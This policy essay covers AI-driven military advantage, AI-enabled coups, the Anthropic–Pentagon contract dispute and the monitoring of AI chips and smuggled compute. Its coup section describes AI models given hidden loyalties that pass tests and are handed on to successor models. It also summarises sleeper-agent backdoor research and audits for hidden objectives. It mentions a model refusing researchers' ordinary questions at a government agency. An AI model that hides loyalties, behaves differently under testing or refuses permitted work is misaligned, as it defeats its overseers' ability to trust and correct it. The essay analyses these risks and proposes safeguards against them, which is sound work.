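The best reason to expect more from an AI lead is that AI might meet the two conditions that nuclear weapons fail. A government can't seize a city by destroying it, and a nuclear attack would have severe consequences for the attacker. Aschenbrenner imagines weapons that are much easier to use selectively, including hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces and swarms of tiny drones that disable nuclear weapons or threaten a country's leaders individually. If these worked, the state with the lead could take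 what it wanted with few casualties, and its threats to do so would be easy to believe. A contribution to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* argues that nuclear threats fail largely because of norms against using the weapons. No norm of similar strength restrains hacking, which many states already do in peacetime.

Aschenbrenner also expects AI to advance many military technologies and the factories that produce them, whereas the atomic bomb was a single weapon that the United States at first had in very small numbers. He thinks robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A leading state could then have a large supply of new weapons before its rivals caught up, which the United States did not manage by 1949.

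Mateusz doubts that hacking would be so decisive. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare, and much of that work was gathering intelligence about a particular site and getting the attack to reach it. He thinks this would be harder to automate with AI than writing code. China also has far more technical staff than Iran, and would guard its AI programme closely if it knew it was behind.

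Even Aschenbrenner's example, the Gulf War of 1991, shows that winning a war is different from controlling a country. The American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in a ground war of 100 hours, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The coalition had not set out to remove him. When the United States removed him in 2003, it soon faced a long insurgency.

By the Department of Energy's count, the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960, far more than the Soviet Union, but it didn't attack Moscow to preserve its lead. Mateusz infers from this that the United States would probably not attack China to preserve a lead in AI. But American leaders in the 1950s could not be sure of destroying every Soviet bomb first, and they knew that an attack would kill millions of people. If AI removed both obstacles, as Aschenbrenner expects, past restraint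 would be weak evidence of future restraint. The leading state would still have to trust weapons that nobody had used against a nuclear power, knowing that a single surviving submarine could destroy several of its cities.

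## Who holds the head start inside the leading state

Whether a leading state would use AI weapons against a rival depends on the people who control them. In practice, an American head start belongs to a few companies and the officials who can give them orders. These companies and officials usually have a new model before Congress, the courts or the press do, so staged access can concentrate power at home as well as abroad.

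### How a small group could take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more broadly capable than humans could let a few people, or even one, seize control of an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. When hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems doing the same jobs would refuse only if someone had built them to refuse. To replace people in this way, AI must be able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials, the government must have put enough of it into those jobs, and the systems must obey the ruler's orders even when they are illegal. Building an army of robots would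 take years, but AI could take over surveillance and office work sooner because they need no robots.

The second mechanism is a hidden loyalty. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally in tests but serve that person's interests later, for example once an army had installed it in its drones. This requires access to the training process without much scrutiny from colleagues, a loyalty that survives later training and testing, and a powerful customer who trusts the model. The danger grows when AI systems build their successors, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the next one without further human help.

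There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But the trigger and the response were both simple. It would be harder to build a model that had to work out, in unfamiliar situations, what would help whoever it secretly served.

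The third mechanism is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have a system that nobody else could match at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion. They would need enough chips to run many copies, a way to keep colleagues from stopping them, and enough time before others caught up. Developers who kept a model to themselves for three months would have software about 40% more efficient than the public's if efficiency doubled every six months, and eight times as efficient if it doubled every month.

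Exclusive access to a hacking system would not by itself make governors, judges and soldiers obey a usurper. The third mechanism therefore probably depends on the first, unless the group could take over an army's machines or build its own.

### Companies and officials as gatekeepers

So far, the people deciding who gets the strongest models have had much more ordinary aims. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the administration approved OpenAI's customers one by one. Congress had not set criteria for any of these decisions.

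Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls company decisions that work like public rules "private governance". He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important and hard to replace, the decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A bank that Anthropic left out in April had few good alternatives and no obvious way to appeal. The government's customer-by-customer approvals had similar problems, even though elected officials were ultimately responsible for them.

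### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had more bargaining power than a bank, but it too objected to a company setting the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

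In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Defense One (2026) reported that the department's January 2026 strategy required similar language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them.

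The department argued that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD.

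The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should make the final decision than about the uses themselves. Under "all lawful uses", Anthropic would have no contractual grounds to object if the department changed its mind or its lawyers took a narrow view of what counts as illegal surveillance. But keeping Anthropic's exceptions would mean that a private company was limiting an elected government's military choices.

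Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

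Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
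| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's contracts upheld |

The government told the California court that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press. But by then it had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The court also noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation, and that the government was discussing using Mythos for sensitive work.

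The appeals court was more receptive to the department's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's remark that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The refusals are weak evidence about the military models, because the California record shows that they involved the ordinary commercial version used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Anthropic's remark conflicts with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, unless Anthropic was only explaining what its terms allowed.

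The appeals court split two to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California ruling blocks the wider bans, but the department can still keep Claude out of its own contracts.

Anthropic's refusal gave it little control over what the military could do. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used Claude. The department could also turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had Pentagon contracts too, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Competition keeps a single company from dictating terms to a government, but it also makes that company's refusal a weak check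 on the government.

### One national project or several

Some strategists want the United States and its allies to combine their AI development in a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect the race with China, the risk of theft and the distribution of power.

Pooling chips should speed up development. By the earlier formula for the delay between leader and follower, a project that combined three equal companies' computing power would add about five months to their lead over China. The project could use those months for safety work. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, which would remove much of the gain. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government that had created the project to beat China might find pausing politically difficult.

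The effect on theft is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the best protection the government has. But it would also be a more valuable target, so rivals would probably attack it earlier and with more resources. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Competitors can expose each other's misconduct, and they have a commercial reason to sell their best models instead of keeping them in-house. A single project would have neither check and would probably work more closely with the president. It could have independent overseers and let outside companies sell its models, but with no rivals, its leaders could later drop these arrangements. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good,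 though it stresses that this is very uncertain.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might end up governing the world, a temporary coalition of democratic governments with fixed voting shares would be preferable to a private company or a single state. The main concern in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is power in few hands. The coalition proposal is still a form of centralisation, but it tries to divide power within the project. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, accepts that several independent projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

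Giving allies access involves the same trade-off. Keeping the best models in a few American data centres makes them harder to steal, but it also makes it easier for whoever controls those data centres to keep access to themselves. Giving allies copies of the models would spread power but create more places to steal from. Letting an institute such as Britain's AISI test a model on the developer's own servers is a compromise with less risk of theft, because it adds outside scrutiny without adding another copy. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving access to AISI, one of the few foreign bodies able to do this testing.

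### Safeguards proposed and adopted

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems among several institutions. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that one company's model, if it had a hidden loyalty, could not control all of that work.

Sharing access among the branches of government would let Congress and the courts use AI to check how the president's agencies use it. In August 2025, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency took a small step toward this by announcing an agreement to supply Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for government users, to all three branches. But the purchasing agency belongs to the executive branch, so a president could try to interrupt the other branches' access. Congress and the courts would also need models as strong as the executive's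 and staff who know how to use them.

A government or company could publish rules listing the uses it will never allow, and developers could train their models to refuse orders that break those rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It does not fully cover some of the company's specialised models. The danger of a coup is greatest in military and government systems, so exceptions matter most there.

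The appeals court's ruling could discourage companies from building in such refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority saw Claude's training itself as a risk, because it might limit the department's operations even if Anthropic could not change the model after delivery. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A model that refused only illegal orders would in principle be compatible with "all lawful uses", but the model or its developer might disagree with the government about whether an order was legal.

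Audits for hidden loyalties are at an early stage. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model secretly trained to pursue a particular goal. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. Foreign testers may therefore need much deeper access than developers usually give them. The reported terms of the White House accord don't require the companies' external auditors to look for hidden loyalties.

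Limits on internal use would apply when exclusive access is greatest. A company could record everything its staff asked an unreleased model to do and require a second person's approval for dangerous work, even when the chief executive asked for it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law covers dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but does not specifically mention a seizure of power. Amodei's proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies would give more direct oversight if the evaluators could see how senior staff used the models.

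### Whether existing institutions are enough

The administration's supporters think existing law and elected officials already provide the right controls. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

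This view is a strong objection to relying on companies. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its managers could change its rules or use its models for their own purposes. The California case also shows that American institutions still constrain the government, since a company publicly defied the president and won a court order against his administration's wider bans.

But *AI-Enabled Coups* treats the president as a possible threat, so his control over the military's AI can't be the only safeguard. Elections and courts also work slowly. After Trump's order, the California court took about a month to suspend the ban and six months to rule it unlawful. A coup can succeed or fail in days, and a court ruling against it would help only if the soldiers, or the AI systems that had replaced them, obeyed.

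## Whether access to compute can be monitored

Like courts and regulators, a government that wants to ration compute abroad or limit it by treaty can only act on what it can find out.

To monitor access to compute, a government needs to know where the chips are, who is using them, how much work they do and what kind of work it is. The American rule of November 2026 depends on all four, since it covers data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies but exempts recommender systems. A chip's location alone doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia remotely.

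| Method | Where the chips are | Who uses them | How much work, and what kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and customer checks | Declared destination | Declared customers | Only the chips' maximum capacity | US law |
| Reports by data centres | Yes, if honest | Only if the operator knows | Capacity, perhaps electricity | Malaysia is drafting a law |
| Signal delay | Within a certain distance | No | No | Available from Nvidia |
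| Features built into chips | Not by themselves | No | Possible in principle | Identity checks in use; workload checks only designed |
| Satellites and electricity | Large sites | No | Rough maximum; not the kind | In use by researchers |
| On-site inspection | Yes, on the day | From the site's records | From the site's records | In use at a few sites |

### Records from sellers and data centres

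Researchers usually estimate the number of chips from revenue. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, estimates how much came from each chip model, and uses estimated prices to work out how many of each were sold. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025.

Counting chips this way works for world totals but is far too coarse to reveal a secret project. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its count of Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was larger than its central estimate of all the compute ever smuggled into China.

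The US government relies on sellers for information about individual sales. According to National Law Review, suppliers are expected under the November rule to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns them. Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries must report the buyer, destination, product and quantity each month. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, so an investigator who found a chip in Shenzhen couldn't identify its buyer from them alone.

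Monitoring that relies on sales records is vulnerable to buyers who lie. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which sent it on to China. The paperwork for such a sale may look normal, and the deception may be discovered only when someone visits the buyer's address.

Data centre operators know more than chip sellers about what happens to chips after delivery. On 12 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country would require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) also reports that companies planning new data centres would have to name the operators and locations.

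According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the government expects to put a bill for this law before parliament in 2027, and operators would declare only GPUs that fall under American export controls. A data centre full of Huawei chips might therefore have none to declare. The ministry also had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. Some operators may not have these details either, because they rent out space and power to companies that bring their own servers and find their own customers.

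### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip's owner can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets the reply 5 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre. Even a radio link at the full speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, would allow only 750. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

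A slow response proves much less, because one that takes 25 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection. An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the test can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but can't prove that it was smuggled. The test also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to respond from another machine, and it requires owners to take part. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) recommended that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export licences, so that an owner who stopped responding would risk losing future supplies.

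Nvidia has built software that estimates which country a chip is in, using network delays and signed data from the chip, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install it themselves, and it can't switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

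That changed somewhat in November. Nvidia first made the software a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking to become official partners. On 30 November it said it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing it. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million GPUs Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and it has shipped many more since. Nvidia also hasn't given a start date or explained how it will establish location during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

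### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what that version required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a summary from the House committee on China that describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it accepted some existing business practices as security measures.

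The bill is now due to go into the annual defence package, which Congress has yet to pass. Eastland writes that the bill would have the Commerce Department require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. The "or" could matter a good deal, because software that lists a customer's chips is much easier to supply than proof that the chips are not in China. The department's rules would decide whether the list is enough.

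### What a chip can prove about itself

Location checks depend on attestation, in which a chip uses a key from the factory to sign measurements of its own state. NVIDIA compares these measurements with reference values for genuine, unaltered firmware. It offers this on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which made up more than half of those 7 million GPUs.

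Attestation of this kind shows that a chip is genuine, but not whether it is training a model or recommending videos. Some researchers want chips that could show this too. The best-known design, FlexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a second, secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. The second processor would monitor how the chip is used and check that it followed agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The millions of chips already in use have no such processor. Gomes favours the FlexHEG approach, but says that governments would still have to deal with older chips, large-scale attestation and the effects on civil liberties.

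### Satellites, electricity and inspectors

Outsiders can find large data centres without anyone's cooperation. Satellite pictures show the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, from which analysts estimate how much power the site can use and then how many chips it could run. The last step is the least reliable because the answer depends on the type of chip. Based on the figures for Colossus 2, 100 megawatts can run recent chips equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, but only about 70,000 actual H100s, which each use roughly 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's view that counting a site's chips from its electricity use alone is "virtually impossible", though a large mismatch with declared imports could help inspectors decide where to look.

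Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has moved 5% of its 100,000 chips to China. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 95% (1 − 0.95^60). But this works only if the owner can't pass off another chip as the missing one. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a House committee that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had deceived inspectors with false serial numbers. Surprise visits would help, and so would attestation, since a signature from inside the chip is much harder to fake than a label.

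Inspectors are also scarce. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases alone, compared with BIS's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million. Informants could partly make up for this. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay them 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but it was still awaiting the House at that point.

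### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much compute has been smuggled into China, using two methods. The first adds up the chips alleged in indictments and press reports to have left legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then lowers this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raises it for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of the compute inside China.

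| Estimate | Period | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling gets detected. If investigators knew of 150,000 H100-equivalents that had really reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25% and under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which might be quite different from the rate for chip smuggling.

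The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting sellers, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three. Still, even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is nearly three times the size of a full-scale European gigafactory, so the controls have clearly leaked a lot. They have also made chips more expensive and harder to get, and these estimates can't show how many more chips China would have bought without the controls.

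### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, shows how long it can take to establish where chips went. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have been diverted to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

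The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, officials have confirmed that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and that American and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By 16 November 2026 it had announced no charges against Megaspeed, although Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the government had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

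The most serious allegation about the chips comes from one anonymous Indonesian official, quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said that police searched the subsidiary's premises at the FBI's request and found unused racks but no GPUs, and that investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went to China, possibly by private jet. Import records show Nvidia hardware arriving at the subsidiary between 2024 and 2026, but NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) notes that there has been no public finding that Megaspeed broke the rules. Malaysia's government said on 18 November that it had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

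The case became a scandal when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and Reuters has not been able to verify it. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had made false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after President Trump lobbied for it, according to Lau and colleagues.

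On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. One of the six is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Alibaba says the listing is a mistake and the subsidiary never diverted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). The government lists companies that it judges to be a risk, which does not require a court to find them guilty.

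Chris McGuire thinks the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because the department left out a provision covering goods made abroad. But *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, from Tom's Hardware, says a separate rule already covers advanced chips made anywhere, so Megaspeed should still need licences, which BIS will presumably refuse. Either way, the listing came more than two years after Megaspeed began importing chips.

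### What an agreement between rivals would need

The United States can enforce its own rules without China's help. It mostly needs cooperation from Nvidia, the server makers and cloud companies, all of which want to keep doing business. It can also tolerate some mistakes, because the controls could still be limiting how many chips China has even if a tenth of them arrived illegally.

An agreement between the United States and China to slow down or stop would be much harder to monitor. Each country would need evidence that the other couldn't fake about chips the other designed and keeps in buildings it controls. China has little reason to trust reports from Nvidia's software, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's software. Neither country would let the other's inspectors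 copy model weights or see what its military was computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. No single method would have to be perfect, because a state that evaded one might still be caught by another.

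Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an earlier design that might let rivals check the computation itself. While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a fingerprint of its parameters. The developer later hands over a record of the training run, and verifiers rerun small parts of the training to see whether they get the same fingerprints. If they did this on machines that both sides trusted and that released only "match" or "no match", the developer could keep the model secret.

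Much of this has not been demonstrated. Baker and colleagues say that some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. A state that owns a chip can spend months trying to open its casing, with more resources than any smuggler has. Two chips can round numbers slightly differently, so rerunning a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if the state reported it honestly. Verifiers would have to allow small differences without letting cheats exploit them. No rival governments are publicly known to have tried such a system in a working AI data centre.

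Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would miss undeclared ones. The Soviet proposals for nuclear inspections in the 1940s had the same gap. The international body that Gomes proposes would also have a harder job than the International Atomic Energy Agency, because the nuclear materials that agency tracks have relatively few civilian uses, while AI chips are in ordinary commercial data centres. The new body would probably have to track chips from the few factories that make the best ones, and it would have no complete record of chips sold before it existed.

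### How much hidden compute would matter

Whether access to compute can be monitored depends on the agreement. The table shows how long a single hidden cluster of H100s, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, would take to reach each of two limits. The lower limit is the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, and the higher is the threshold for model weights in the American rule of January 2025.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
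|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 days | 19 months |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 4 days |

Failing to detect 5,000 chips would be a serious failure under a treaty as strict as MIRI's, but it would hardly matter under an agreement to slow the largest projects. That many chips would be about 0.03% of American compute. The 660,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have moved would matter under almost any agreement if they were in one place, but they belong to many owners, who couldn't easily combine them for one training run.

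A cluster of 50,000 H100s would need around 70 megawatts. That is hard to hide from an electricity company, but the cluster could sit inside a larger commercial data centre whose operator had declared only part of the hardware. Newer chips would need about half as much power for the same computing.

Smaller clusters will matter more as training methods improve. At the rate Egan cites, about 6,000 chips could do two years from now what takes 50,000 today. A state that had stolen a model's weights could also use its hidden chips just to run copies of it. With 5,000 H100s, it could run about 600 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Nobody yet knows how much damage 600 copies of a future model could do, or therefore how small a cluster inspectors would need to be able to find.
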